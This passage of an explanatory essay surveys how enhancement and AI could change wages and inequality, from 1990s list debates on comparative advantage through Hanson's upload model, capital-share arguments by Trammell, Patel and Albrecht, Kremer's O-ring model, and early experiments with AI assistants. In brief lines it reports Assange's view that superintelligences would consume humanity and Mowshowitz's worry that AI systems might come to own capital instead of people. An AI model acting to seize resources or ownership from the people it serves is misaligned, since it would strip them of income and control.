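Paul Hughes replied to Witham the same day, arguing that self-sufficient "haves" would have no economic reason to keep the "have-nots" around and might see them as rivals for resources or as a threat. The one reason he saw to keep them was that other people are interesting. If the English nobility of the sixteenth century had become self-sufficient and killed everyone else in Europe, he wrote, few people would have been left to write new plays. He wondered whether AI could supply the novelty instead.

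Sandberg expected contact to last longer. Even in the February 1998 post where he predicted growing differences, he saw no reason why very advanced people could not work with less advanced ones who had different specialities. In the September debate he explicitly cited comparative advantage, and added that people who teach others gain better customers and partners. But he conceded that people with advanced knowledge might trade it mainly with each other, because others have little knowledge to offer in return, and so spread it only among those already ahead.

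In the same debate, Max More argued that even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It would also have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would mostly work at the pace of slower organisations, and would speed up the economy a little as it joined in. He therefore predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He compared this to business computing, which took decades to visibly raise productivity because companies first had to reorganise their work.

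His argument is strongest if there are only one or a few superintelligences. Millions of them could form their own companies and trade with each other, so ordinary people would no longer limit how fast they could work.

Vinge and the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford disagreed about whether people who went through a Singularity would still depend on those who stayed behind, and neither gave evidence. Benford thought they would still need physical necessities and protection from an "outraged humanity", and that physical power would depend on dealing with everyone else. Vinge found it plausible that transcendent beings would soon have their own infrastructure and would not especially depend on the rest.

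Even if Vinge is right about the infrastructure, trade might continue. The enhanced woman in the example is already self-sufficient, since she can cook and program faster than anyone who might work for her. She still buys meals because that takes less of her time than cooking them. To predict separation, Vinge would also have to show that dealing with ordinary people is not worth the trouble.

Damien Sullivan suggested in September 1998 that the world was already divided like the galaxy in Vinge's novels, where civilisations in the upper parts make products that those below cannot copy, even when they understand them, and trade these for raw materials and art. He compared the upper civilisations to Western countries, among which he counted Japan, and the lower ones to the rest of the world. He thought the people were much alike, but that reliable contracts, mass literacy and greater trust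 let rich countries organise far more complicated work. Some people moved from poor countries to rich ones, while the conditions that made countries rich spread only slowly.

He exaggerated, because poorer countries also sold factory goods, and Japan itself had once been far behind. But his comparison suggests how trade between very unequal partners might go. In Comin and Mestieri's data, people outside the West became much richer but still fell further behind. Trade was one of many influences on their incomes, so this shows only that trading for a long time does not guarantee a smaller gap.

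### When trade stops being worthwhile

Members of the list returned to comparative advantage in August 1999. Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, had written that superintelligences would grind up humanity for spare atoms, and that expecting anything else was religious faith. Sandberg (1999), in *SI Comparative Advantage*, replied that it makes economic sense to include even "lesser" creatures in an economy. A mind busy redesigning itself might give someone one of its old "cognitive cores" in exchange for writing its new user interface. The core would be income for the recipient and would also help them catch up.

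Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees don't get hired as janitors. Robert Bradbury, another list member, answered that comparative advantage applies only if both parties can do the job. Chimpanzees also can't agree to a contract or follow detailed instructions, while unenhanced people can do both. Still, dealing with someone can take so much effort that their work is not worth buying.

In the example, an hour of the man's cooking creates a total gain of nine programs. The woman would have to give up ten programs to cook the two meals herself, while he gives up one. She can write nine programs in 5.4 minutes. If she spends longer than that explaining, checking and paying for an hour of his work, the trade leaves no gain to share.

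Now suppose she becomes ten times as fast at everything. His hour still creates a gain of nine programs, but she can now write those in 32 seconds. If dealing with him takes her a minute, she will stop trading with him, although he cooks as well as ever. Cheap software could handle the trade for her, or she could trade with people slightly less able than herself, who in turn trade with people slightly less able than themselves. Sandberg expected a long chain of this kind.

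*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models a similar problem inside companies. In one example, AI improves at coordination while people remain more skilled at the tasks themselves. Adding people to a company then improves its task skills but makes coordination harder, especially in a large company. Large AI companies undercut the companies that employ people until those companies disappear, and wages fall to what people could get without those jobs. The example uses chosen values, so it shows how this could happen, not how likely it is.

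Distance and changing tastes can also end trade. Bradbury noted that somebody in the world is surely the best at making flint spearheads, but that person has no thriving company because hardly anyone wants spearheads. If enhanced people stopped eating, the cook would have to find something else to sell.

A machine could also do the work for less. Suppose the man earns four programs an hour by selling meals at two programs each, and a company then offers machine-made meals at 0.4 programs each. He does better to stop cooking and write one program an hour, which buys 2.5 meals. That is slightly more than the two meals an hour he could cook for himself without trading, but his income in programs has fallen by three-quarters.

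Competition for land or energy can leave the man with even less than he would have had alone. Yudkowsky added in his 1999 post that the argument fails if the worst producers use resources that the best producers could use better. Suppose the man rents a kitchen where he makes two meals an hour and a robot could make 20. If the robot costs the equivalent of three meals an hour to run, its owner can offer up to 17 meals an hour in rent. The man can offer at most two, which would leave him nothing to eat. But if he owns the kitchen, he can rent it out for, say, 15 meals an hour and stop working.

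### Trade with far abler AI

Economists now argue about trade between people and AI in much the same terms. Smith (2024) argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. An hour with a human doctor might be worth $200, and an hour with an AI doctor $1,000. If the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, using it for medicine would be wasteful. With the AI working as an engineer and the person as a doctor, they would together produce $2,200.

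This depends on computing power being scarce in a way that human labour is not. Smith thinks more computing power would not remove the scarcity, because a richer society would want more from AI and the best uses of AI would become more valuable. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* adds that chips are approaching physical limits. Their gate pitch, the spacing between transistor gates, is about 48 nanometres, and a carbon atom is about 0.34 nanometres wide. That leaves room for roughly a 140-fold improvement. This is weak evidence for lasting scarcity, because shrinking transistors 140-fold in both directions would fit almost 20,000 times as many on a chip, and companies can also make more chips.

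*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) explains why people and AI would not stay specialised. Suppose AI writes all the programs and people cook all the meals. As computing power grows, the number of programs keeps rising while the number of meals stays fixed. If people need meals as well as programs, an extra meal eventually becomes so valuable that it is worth using some AI for cooking. AI then does both jobs, and its costs set the prices. Economists call AI the large partner in this case.

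Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, while some supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, may remain entirely human. In both kinds of work, nobody earns more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them. The cook's earnings are limited in the same way. The enhanced woman would not trade more than ten programs for two meals, because she could cook the meals herself in the six minutes she needs to write ten programs.

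Smith imagines a society so rich that people happily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. In Restrepo's model, they would not pay $2,000 if an AI could provide an equally good appointment for $50. Wages stay above zero but stop growing with the economy, so the gap between wages and income from computing power grows without limit, in both absolute and relative terms.

He illustrates this with estimates that a human brain does 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, and that all computers together might eventually do 10^54. Even at the higher estimate for a brain, eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10^26 of the total. That limit is very distant, since the AI chips that companies had sold by the end of 2025 could do about 4 × 10^22 operations per second, equivalent to 40,000 to 4 million brains.

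Restrepo also argues that total wages would be no lower than before AI. A group of workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If companies paid workers less than that in total, the economy could produce more by moving some of them into the zone, so it was not using them efficiently. Some workers' wages could still fall. The argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that AI companies want, though Restrepo expects AI to help increase the supply of both.

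Horses are the usual example of what can go wrong. Smith writes that they were still good at pulling things after cars arrived, but they took up city land and human care that people could use more profitably. *What about the horses* offers a more hopeful precedent. Wages rose as the number of workers soared, even though each worker was competing with other people, who were perfect substitutes, because better technology and more capital outweighed the competition. A reader of the post objected in a comment that standard examples of comparative advantage assume a fixed number of workers, while people can build far more AI systems or engines whenever it pays to do so. Horses had also prospered at first, when trains made their work more valuable.

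Several writers on both sides agree that comparative advantage alone guarantees very little. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people differ enough from AI to specialise and trade with it, but concedes that this is "not a mathematical deduction". *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that no economic law ensures enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above a given level. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects people to remain useful for checking AI's work and setting its goals, but calls this advantage "strictly provisional".

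When Smith reposted his essay in 2026, he stressed that he had described a possibility, which depends on limits that apply to AI but not to people. If AI companies could turn any amount of energy into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or food. He now favours some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres use.

Such a limit would matter most to people who own nothing that AI companies want. In Restrepo's model, the combined total of wages and rents from land and other scarce resources rises even when competition for those resources lowers wages. A landowner could therefore lose a job to AI and still become richer, while a tenant who lost the same job would also face a higher rent.

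## If skilled minds can be copied, what happens to wages and to owners?

The enhanced programmer bought meals from the unenhanced cook because her own time was scarce. If she could copy her mind, a copy could cook for her, and she would buy the cook's meals only if they cost less than the copy's. Four years before the exchange between Sandberg and Witham, Hanson had worked out what such copying would do to wages. He was writing about uploads, which are working computer copies of particular human brains.

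### How copying lowers wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumed that engineers would learn to copy a brain before they learned to design an artificial mind. They would scan the brain, model each small part and run the model on a computer, without understanding how the whole brain worked. The resulting copy, called an upload, could do any mental work the original person could do.

His main example is a contract lawyer. Suppose human contract lawyers earn $150,000 a year, while a copy of an uploaded lawyer costs $15,000 a year to run: $10,000 to repay the loan for the copy's computer and body, and $5,000 for electricity and repairs. If the upload thinks a copy's life would be worth living with another $5,000 a year to spend, she will agree to more copies whenever the wage is above $20,000. Lenders will finance them. But every new copy competes for the same legal work, so the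 wage falls to $20,000.

Another upload might refuse to make copies for less than $50,000 a year, but Hanson pointed out that a few uploads willing to accept less are enough to bring the wage down, as long as they don't conspire to limit their numbers. Most contract lawyers would then be copies of whichever qualified upload accepted the lowest wage. Many of the original lawyers would lose their jobs, even though there would be more lawyers than before.

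The same would happen in trades that no upload has learned yet, because a lender could pay to train one and then copy it. If training a surgeon costs $10 million, a million copies can repay it at $10 each. Suppose surgeons used to earn $400,000 and clerks $40,000. If uploads in both jobs need the same hardware and accept the same standard of living, they would all earn about $20,000. The market would almost eliminate the gap in pay, both as a ratio and in dollars, by making both groups poorer.

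Hanson saw some limits to this. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. A million copies of one person might also be less creative than a million different people. And a family of copies might agree to restrict its numbers and charge more, much as software companies charge more than a copy costs to make.

Few people today would agree to live on so little. Hanson replied that the uploads willing to do so would make the most copies of themselves, so their values would soon dominate. He expected them to give up any comfort that did not make them more productive in the long run, but not to become as poor as possible.

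### Who gains from cheap minds?

Hanson expected total wealth to rise while wages fell. Customers would get cheap legal work, and landowners, lenders and the owners of computer factories would earn more. In the lawyer example, half of each copy's wage goes to its lender, so a million copies pay lenders $10 billion a year.

He therefore advised people to depend less on their wages. They could save more, buy shares in many kinds of business, including those that lend to uploads, and perhaps exchange a fraction of their future wages for other investments. Someone who did this in time "could stop working, yet get richer and richer". This advice is sensible for people with savings but much less useful to someone with nothing to invest. Buyers would also pay little for future wages once they expected wages to fall.

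Hanson recommended that governments tax uploads and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out, rather than ban copying, which some other country would probably allow. He conceded that politicians might fail to identify the losers. If every copy counts as a person, such a tax would also take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

He also thought that delaying uploads could make the outcome less equal. Computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job before anybody else had a chance.

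### Machines that help workers and machines that replace them

Hanson later put the argument into a standard model of economic growth, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Output, Y, is

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Ordinary computers complement workers: the more of them there are, the more an extra worker adds to output. Machines as intelligent as people replace workers, so Hanson counted them as part of L.

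At first, intelligent machines cost too much to be worth building, and wages rise with output per person. Once the machines are cheap enough, investors build them until an hour of human work earns no more than an hour of machine work. From then on, wages fall as fast as the price of computers. The table shows the results when the human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year and computer prices halve every two years.

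| | Before intelligent machines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per year | 4.3% | 45% |
| Time for output to double | 16 years | 18 months |
| Human wages | rise 2.8% a year | halve every two years |

Suppose two equally able people have the same income when the second period begins, but one lives on wages and the other on a fixed share of the economy's capital. Ten years later, the worker's income has fallen to 1/32 of what it was, while the owner's has grown about 90-fold. The owner now earns almost 2,900 times as much as the worker. They are still equally able, so the gap now comes from ownership rather than ability.

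This result depends heavily on whether any work remains exclusively human. Hanson also considered an economy in which customers insist on human service for some jobs, so human labour's exponent in the equation falls from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero. Output then doubles every 27 months. Wages drop to a fifth of their former level, but then rise by about 30% a year and recover within six years.

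In a more gradual version of the model, computers take over one type of job after another. Human wages are then proportional to output per person times the share of job types that people still do. If output per person doubles while that share falls from 80% to 60%, wages rise by half. If output per person doubles again while the share falls from 20% to 5%, wages halve. So a long period of rising wages, such as the one since the Industrial Revolution, does not show that machines will always raise wages.

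In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson compared the tasks machines can do to an ocean rising over a landscape of human tasks. Cars put saddle makers out of work but raised the pay of machinists and designers. Wages could collapse, however, if the ocean reached a wide plateau, where machines became good enough at a great many jobs at about the same time. In one of his calculations, machines go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years.

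Hanson expected uploads to come before human-level AI, but the reverse now looks likely. This makes his argument about wages more relevant, because a company can copy a trained AI model as easily as an upload and does not have to pay it.

### Enhanced people as a separate species

The Darden School of Business summarises two of the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz's scenarios for what might happen to people without enhancements. In one, the wealthiest people buy the latest technology and become so much more productive than everyone else that they are in effect a separate species. In the other, superintelligent machines develop apart from humanity and form an economy that can function without people.

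Unenhanced workers fall behind in both cases. They become poorer in absolute terms only if they also need something scarce and enhanced people or machines increase the demand for it. Suppose a worker earns 100 and spends 40 on food, housing and energy. If richer bidders push these prices up by 5% a year and the wage stays the same, these necessities will cost the entire wage after about 19 years. Workers can avoid this if they own enough land or energy, or if a government gives them an income that rises with the prices.

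The first scenario also requires enhancement to remain too expensive for most people, and Witham's argument about sellers gives some reason to doubt that it will. The second does not depend on the price of enhancement, because even people with good enhancements would lose their jobs if machines could do the work for less than it cost to feed them.

### Will capital own everything?

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, started a wide debate in December 2025 about who would own such an economy. It revisits the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more of their income and get higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right once machines can do all work.

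In the past, capital needed workers. A third hammer adds little to what a worker can produce, so as the rich bought more hammers, the return on hammers fell and wages rose. Economists measure how easily capital can replace workers, or the reverse, with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and companies respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. The table shows capital's share of income after capital per worker grows, assuming the share starts at 40% and technology does not otherwise change.

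| Elasticity of substitution | Capital per worker doubles | Capital per worker rises 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 49% | 87% |

Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates that found capital has not been a good substitute for labour in the United States. They expect robots and AI to raise the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1, because a robot remains useful without a worker to operate it. Capital's share of income would then rise towards 100% as robots multiplied.

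How unequal this would make people depends on who owns the capital. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, so they could not follow Hanson's advice to invest. The poorer half hold roughly half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and ordinary houses are of little use in robot production.

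Even so, inequality would not have to keep rising. If everybody earned the same return, saved the same share of it and paid the same tax rate, the ratio between any two fortunes would stay constant, although the absolute gap would grow. Trammell and Patel illustrate this with an income Gini coefficient of 0.95, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has all of it. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

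Small differences in returns would add up, though. If one person's fortune grows two percentage points a year faster than another's, the ratio between them grows about 2.7-fold in 50 years. Differences in saving matter more when returns are high. Suppose one person reinvests 90% of their returns and another reinvests 50%. At a return of 10% a year, the ratio between their fortunes grows 7.4-fold in 50 years, and at 100% a year it grows that much in five years.

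Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep earning better returns, partly because ordinary investors cannot buy shares in many fast-growing private companies. Such companies hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. AI might help small investors pool their savings to invest in these companies, but Trammell and Patel doubt this would remove the advantage of the rich entirely.

They also expect poor countries to stop catching up. These countries have often grown quickly by importing machines that make their workers more productive. Once machines can run without workers, a large workforce no longer attracts investment, and income per person stays roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with.

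### Does capital have to win completely?

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agreed that capital's share might rise a lot but thought it unlikely to reach 100%. Unless labour becomes completely worthless, a 100% share requires capital to grow without limit. People will keep adding capital only while the return covers depreciation and the reward savers want for waiting. Depreciation may be 30% a year for AI hardware, because new models make old ones obsolete, and the reward for waiting is perhaps 3%. The return would therefore have to stay above 33% a year forever, however many machines there were and however scarce land and energy became.

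A robot that builds a copy of itself every year would easily exceed 33% at first. But Albrecht is right that this would not prove it could stay above 33% forever. He suggests capital's share might level off at 70 or 80%.

That would still leave many people with a much smaller share of total income. Suppose the poorer half of the population receives half of all wages, which is a generous assumption, and 1% of all capital income. They get about 30% of total income if capital's share is 40%, but only about 11% if it is 80%. So the forecast of extreme inequality doesn't depend on labour's share reaching zero, although a forecast of a permanently growing gap between workers and owners may depend on it.

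Demand for human company could also protect wages. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell imagines people who enjoy machine-made goods, K, and human services, L, according to

u = 10·(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In this example, machines can give people up to ten units of satisfaction, and human services at most one. If labour (L) stays at 1, its share of spending rises from 12% when capital (K) is 2 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. The share rises because people eventually have all the machine-made goods they want and prefer more human services, such as concerts.

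Trammell doubts that this will happen, because machines will also offer new things that people do not tire of so quickly, such as extra years of life. Live performances take up time that people could spend on better machine-made entertainment. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of American GDP today, and wages in the sector make up less than 0.6%. Even if labour's share stayed high, most of the money might go to a few star performers.

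Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, thinks performers are the wrong example. In an interview with Patel in June 2026, he said patients might pay extra for a human doctor to deliver a diagnosis and offer support, even if AI did the rest. In one of his experiments, people paid much more for a unique art print if a person had made it. When he told them there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot, while that of the AI print did not change. This suggests people value a personal connection, which is hard to mass-produce, but nobody knows how many jobs that could support.

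### Taxing capital, consumption or land

Trammell and Patel recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, preferably worldwide, since owners could otherwise move new robot factories to countries with lower taxes. They accept that the tax would slow growth, but see no other way to keep ownership itself from becoming extremely concentrated.

Albrecht objects that workers would pay for this tax as long as their labour still mattered. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax and the government takes half, they will finance only machines that return at least 10% before tax. Companies then have fewer machines, workers produce less and wages fall. Coordination between countries would not prevent this, because savers could spend their money instead of investing it. The tax could still reduce the relative gap, and the revenue might more than make up for lost wages if the government shared it out,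 though total income would be lower.

In *Taxation in a strong AI world* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen suggested taxing homes in good locations, health care, and luxuries such as paintings and yachts. He also doubted that owners would keep most of the gains, because someone whose AI could make everything would earn nothing by hoarding the output and would have to cut prices until other people could buy it. This is a good reason to expect cheap goods but a weaker reason to expect a small wealth gap, because a robot company's customers might mostly be the owners of other robot companies.

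Trammell and Patel later added that a flat tax on all consumption, shared out equally, would not discourage saving in a simple model of this economy. The tax would maintain living standards but would not stop ownership from becoming concentrated. Land taxes have similar strengths and weaknesses. Nobody can move land abroad or produce less of it, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, which limits how much a tax on them can raise. Sharing that 5% equally would give everyone a twentieth of the average income. If average income had grown 20-fold, each share would equal today's average income, even if the richest had a billion times more.

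Whether that is good enough depends on which gap matters. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies, though he worries that extreme wealth brings political power. He also questions the debate's assumption that people will still own the capital when AI systems are far more capable than they are. If AI systems came to own it, human investors would lose their income, as workers already had.

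### What had happened by 2026?

Figures for the whole economy don't clearly show any of this yet. Workers have received roughly 60% of income for a very long time. Trammell and Patel report that capital's share has recently risen as high as 44% in American businesses outside farming, which leaves 56% for labour. They also report that capital's share is lower and steadier in the economy as a whole. Imas cited research that finds no fall in labour's share when the accounting rules are kept the same. Those who do see a fall usually date it to the past 20 or 30 years, so much of it happened before companies had useful AI assistants.

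A fall in labour's share of income is a doubtful sign that companies are adopting AI agents, though Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (July 2026) called it the "surefire marker". Capital's share in rich countries has moved between 20 and 40% in the past for other reasons. A fall in labour's share is also a poor guide to living standards. If it fell from 60% to 56% while output per worker grew by 10%, average pay would still rise by nearly 3%.

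Imas said in June that a larger share of prime-age Americans had jobs than at any time except around 2000. But people can keep working and still lose income. Between 1920 and 1940, American telephone companies replaced their operators with automatic equipment, and many of the operators ended up in lower-paying jobs. National employment figures would not show a similar move to lower-paying work today.

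In Hanson's model, wages collapse because machine workers keep getting cheaper. However, Patel noted that renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost more in June 2026 than three years earlier. Better software lets the same chip do far more useful work than it could in 2023, so the cost of replacing an hour of human work may still have fallen.

Imas said that economists lack the data to settle these questions. They do not know how much more of each product people would buy if AI made it cheaper, or how much extra people would pay to keep a human involved. The main American database of the tasks in each job is out of date. In 2026 the economist Paul Krugman wrote that he had become more sceptical of some extreme forecasts about capital and labour, but more worried about how AI would affect the rewards for traditionally valuable skills.

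## How much does greater ability raise income, and who gains most from AI help?

As long as people do most of the work, a reinvestment loop can start only if greater ability raises income. How much it raises income depends on the occupation. A singer who is slightly better than her rivals can earn a thousand times as much as they do, while a slightly better gardener earns only slightly more than other gardeners.

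### Superstars

*The Economics of Superstars* (Sherwin Rosen, 1981) explains how a small difference in talent can produce a large difference in income. Suppose listeners would pay $10 to hear the best singer and $9 to hear the second best. If each sings to a full hall of 500 people, they earn $5,000 and $4,500 a night. Now suppose they sell recordings, which cost nothing to copy, to a million listeners who each want only one. Even if the second-best singer gives hers away, listeners will pay up to $1 for the better one. The best singer can therefore charge just under $1 and earn almost $1 million, while her rival earns nothing, though the difference in talent is still only about 11%.

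Real audiences disagree about who is best, so lesser singers keep some customers. But a small difference in ability is still worth a lot wherever one person's work reaches many people or affects a lot of money. The economist Robert Frank gives the example of a company that earns $10 billion a year and has two candidates for chief executive. If the slightly better one would raise earnings by 3%, hiring her is worth $300 million.

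In such a market, an enhancement that makes someone 1% more able can earn them a fortune if it moves them from second place to first, but almost nothing if it moves them from 5,000th to 4,000th. Early access is therefore most valuable to people already near the top.

### When one mistake ruins the product

Large differences in pay can also arise among people who never serve a mass audience. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models work in which a mistake in any task can destroy the value of the whole product. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had thousands of components, and it exploded because the cold made one of them, a seal called an O-ring, malfunction.

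Each product needs n tasks, and a different worker does each one. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's value that survives their work on average. A q of 0.95 could mean that the worker does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%. If we leave out equipment, a team's expected output is

y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × n × B

where B is the output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. The table compares a team whose members all have a skill of 0.95 with one whose members all have 0.99.

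| Tasks | Output at 0.95, as a share of the maximum | Output at 0.99 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 1.04 |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 62 |

Companies compete for workers, so pay rises with ability as steeply as output does. Equipment makes pay rise even more steeply, because companies give the most expensive machines to the people least likely to waste them.

The model also predicts that able people will work together. Suppose two workers have a skill of 0.9, two have 0.6, and each product takes two tasks. If the two able workers pair up, the pairs produce 81% and 36% of the maximum output for one pair, or 117% in total. Two mixed pairs produce 54% each, or 108% in total. A company that already has one able worker will therefore offer the most to hire a second.

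Kremer pointed out that secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at ordinary bank branches, as the model predicts. He also cited a study of early twentieth-century textile mills, in which one New England worker did the work of 1.5 British, 2.3 German or nearly 6 Indian or Chinese workers with the same equipment. He accepted that each of these facts might have other causes. Andrey and Seth, two economists who discussed the paper on their podcast, found it more convincing about companies than about countries. Andrey initially thought there was about a 60% chance that such links between workers are the main reason able people cluster in the same companies, but only a 30% chance that they are the main reason some countries are more productive than others, and the discussion barely changed these estimates.

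If pay rises faster than ability and the price of further ability stays constant, the exponent p in the reinvestment equation is above 1 and the relative gap grows. But q cannot exceed 1, so the stronger team has less room to improve. In ten-task work, an enhancement that prevented every mistake would raise the output of the 0.95 team by 67% and that of the 0.99 team by only 11%, closing the gap. In Kremer's model, the stronger team can move ahead again, because more skilled workers choose products with more tasks. If the 0.99 team gets the enhancement first, it can take on 100-task products that the other team would almost always ruin.

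### Work that forgives mistakes

Pay within a country differs far less than this model implies. According to *The O-ring sector and the Foolproof sector* (Jones, 2013), skill has a modest effect on wages within a country but a very large effect on productivity differences between countries. In a working paper on the same model, Jones reports that one extra IQ point goes with about 1% more pay for an individual in the United States, while one extra point in a country's average score goes with 6 to 7% more output per worker. Over 15 points, this would mean about 16% more pay for a person but roughly two and a half times the output per worker for a country.

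The national figure is much less reliable than the individual one. Many national IQ averages come from small or unrepresentative samples, and wealth can raise test scores through better schools, food and health care. Jones also cites a study by Hanushek and Kimko that used school tests in mathematics and science instead of IQ tests. National scores predicted economic growth well, but immigrants from high-scoring countries earned only modestly more in the United States than other immigrants. That comparison avoids the poor IQ data but does not rule out that growth improves schools.

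To explain the pattern, Jones added a second kind of work, the Foolproof sector, to Kremer's O-ring work. In the Foolproof sector, two mediocre gardeners can do the work of one excellent gardener. Someone with a skill of 0.9 produces 90% as much as a perfect worker and earns 90% as much. In O-ring work with two tasks, a pair of these workers would produce only 81% as much as a perfect pair, so they do better to stay in Foolproof jobs. Perfect workers can do either kind of job, so they must earn the same in both.

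This gives unenhanced people a surprisingly large benefit from other people's enhancement. Suppose everybody in a country has a skill of 0.9 and O-ring products take ten tasks. If perfect workers would earn 100, these people earn 35, whichever kind of work they do. Then an enhancement makes almost everybody perfect, and their pay rises to 100. Enhanced people will work as gardeners only if that also pays 100. The few people still at 0.9 can therefore earn 90 as gardeners, up from 35. The ratio between the two groups' incomes has grown from 1 to 1.11, and the absolute gap from zero to 10.

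The result depends on enhancement being common. If unenhanced people fill all the Foolproof jobs, employers there no longer have to match what an enhanced worker could earn, and pay can fall far below 90. Jones calls his assumptions stark because they make workers of different skill perfect substitutes in one kind of job and useless to each other in the other, and real workers are neither. The example shows one way unenhanced people could gain, but its numbers are not a forecast.

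### Gains to colleagues and losses to rivals

Able people can also benefit their colleagues directly. In Kremer's model this happens when employers cannot see exactly how skilled people are and so pair them imperfectly. If someone with a skill of 0.6 works beside someone with 0.9 and improves to 0.9, their joint output rises from 54% of the maximum to 81%. If they split the proceeds equally, half the gain goes to the colleague. Kremer concluded that people would invest too little in their own skills, because they ignore the benefit to others, and that governments should subsidise education. The same argument would justify subsidising an enhancement. But as employers get better at recognising ability, enhanced people will increasingly work only with each other, and unenhanced people will gain less from them.

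An enhancement can also raise a person's income by moving them up a ranking. In Frank's example, suppose the weaker candidate for chief executive takes a drug that would let her add another 4% to the company's earnings. She was 3% behind her rival and is now 1% ahead, so she gets the job. The company gains $100 million compared with hiring the rival, but the rival loses as much salary as she gains. If both candidates take the drug, the original favourite gets the job and the company earns $400 million more than it would have without the drug, but neither candidate has improved her chances.

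A survey that compares people's salaries cannot separate these effects. If only one candidate took the drug, the survey would show a large return to it, even though most of her extra salary would disappear once the drug became common.

### What test scores predict

Studies of existing differences in ability give a rough idea of how much employers pay for it. *Returns to Skills around the World* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2015) used a survey that tested adults' skills in 23 countries. Among full-time workers in mid-career, those who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy earned an average of 18% more per hour. The premium was 12 to 15% in the Nordic countries and 28% in the United States. At 18%, somebody two standard deviations above the average, who scores higher than about 98% of the population, earns only 1.4 times the average. The main weakness is that people took the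 test in mid-career, so a demanding and well-paid job may have improved their numeracy.

To buy more ability, high earners also have to save some of their income. Jay Zagorsky's *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (2007) followed Americans born around 1960. Each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, but he found no clear relationship between IQ and wealth after controlling for people's other characteristics. If clever people save no more than others, the reinvestment loop is weak. However, some of the factors he controlled for, such as education, are partly results of ability, so controlling for them hides some of the ways ability could make a person rich.

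In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023), Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol compared the incomes of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on military entrance tests. Average ability rose with income up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The best-paid 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income.

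This suggests that luck, family or other qualities decide who reaches the top, but it is weak evidence that extra ability stops raising income. A few people of ordinary ability who get extremely rich by luck would lower the richest group's average score, even if every extra point of ability still raised expected income. The test also used a nine-point scale, which cannot distinguish among the most able few per cent, and Swedish pay is unusually equal.

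None of these researchers changed anyone's ability, so their figures do not show what an enhancement would do. People with high scores often had richer parents or better schools too, which a drug would not provide. If an enhancement made numeracy common, employers would probably pay a smaller premium for it. The iodised salt that raised American incomes by 11% is better evidence because it changed people's abilities, but it mostly corrected a deficiency. AI assistants offer another test, this time in healthy adults, and researchers can assign them at random.

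### The first experiments with AI assistants

Vinge wanted people and computers to work as a team, and many workers have worked this way with generative AI every day since late 2022. Most early experiments found that weaker workers gained more from AI help than stronger ones, according to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026).

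Noy and Zhang gave 444 college-educated professionals a writing task and gave some of them ChatGPT. It improved the quality of their work by about 0.45 standard deviations and made them considerably faster. People who had written worse without it gained more. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the AI, consultants with access to it worked 25% faster, and quality improved by about 43% among the weaker half and 17% among the stronger half. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30 to 34%, while the most experienced hardly changed.

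If the weaker worker solves two problems an hour and the stronger one solves three, a 34% gain for only the weaker worker raises that worker's rate to about 2.7. The gap between them shrinks in both absolute and relative terms.

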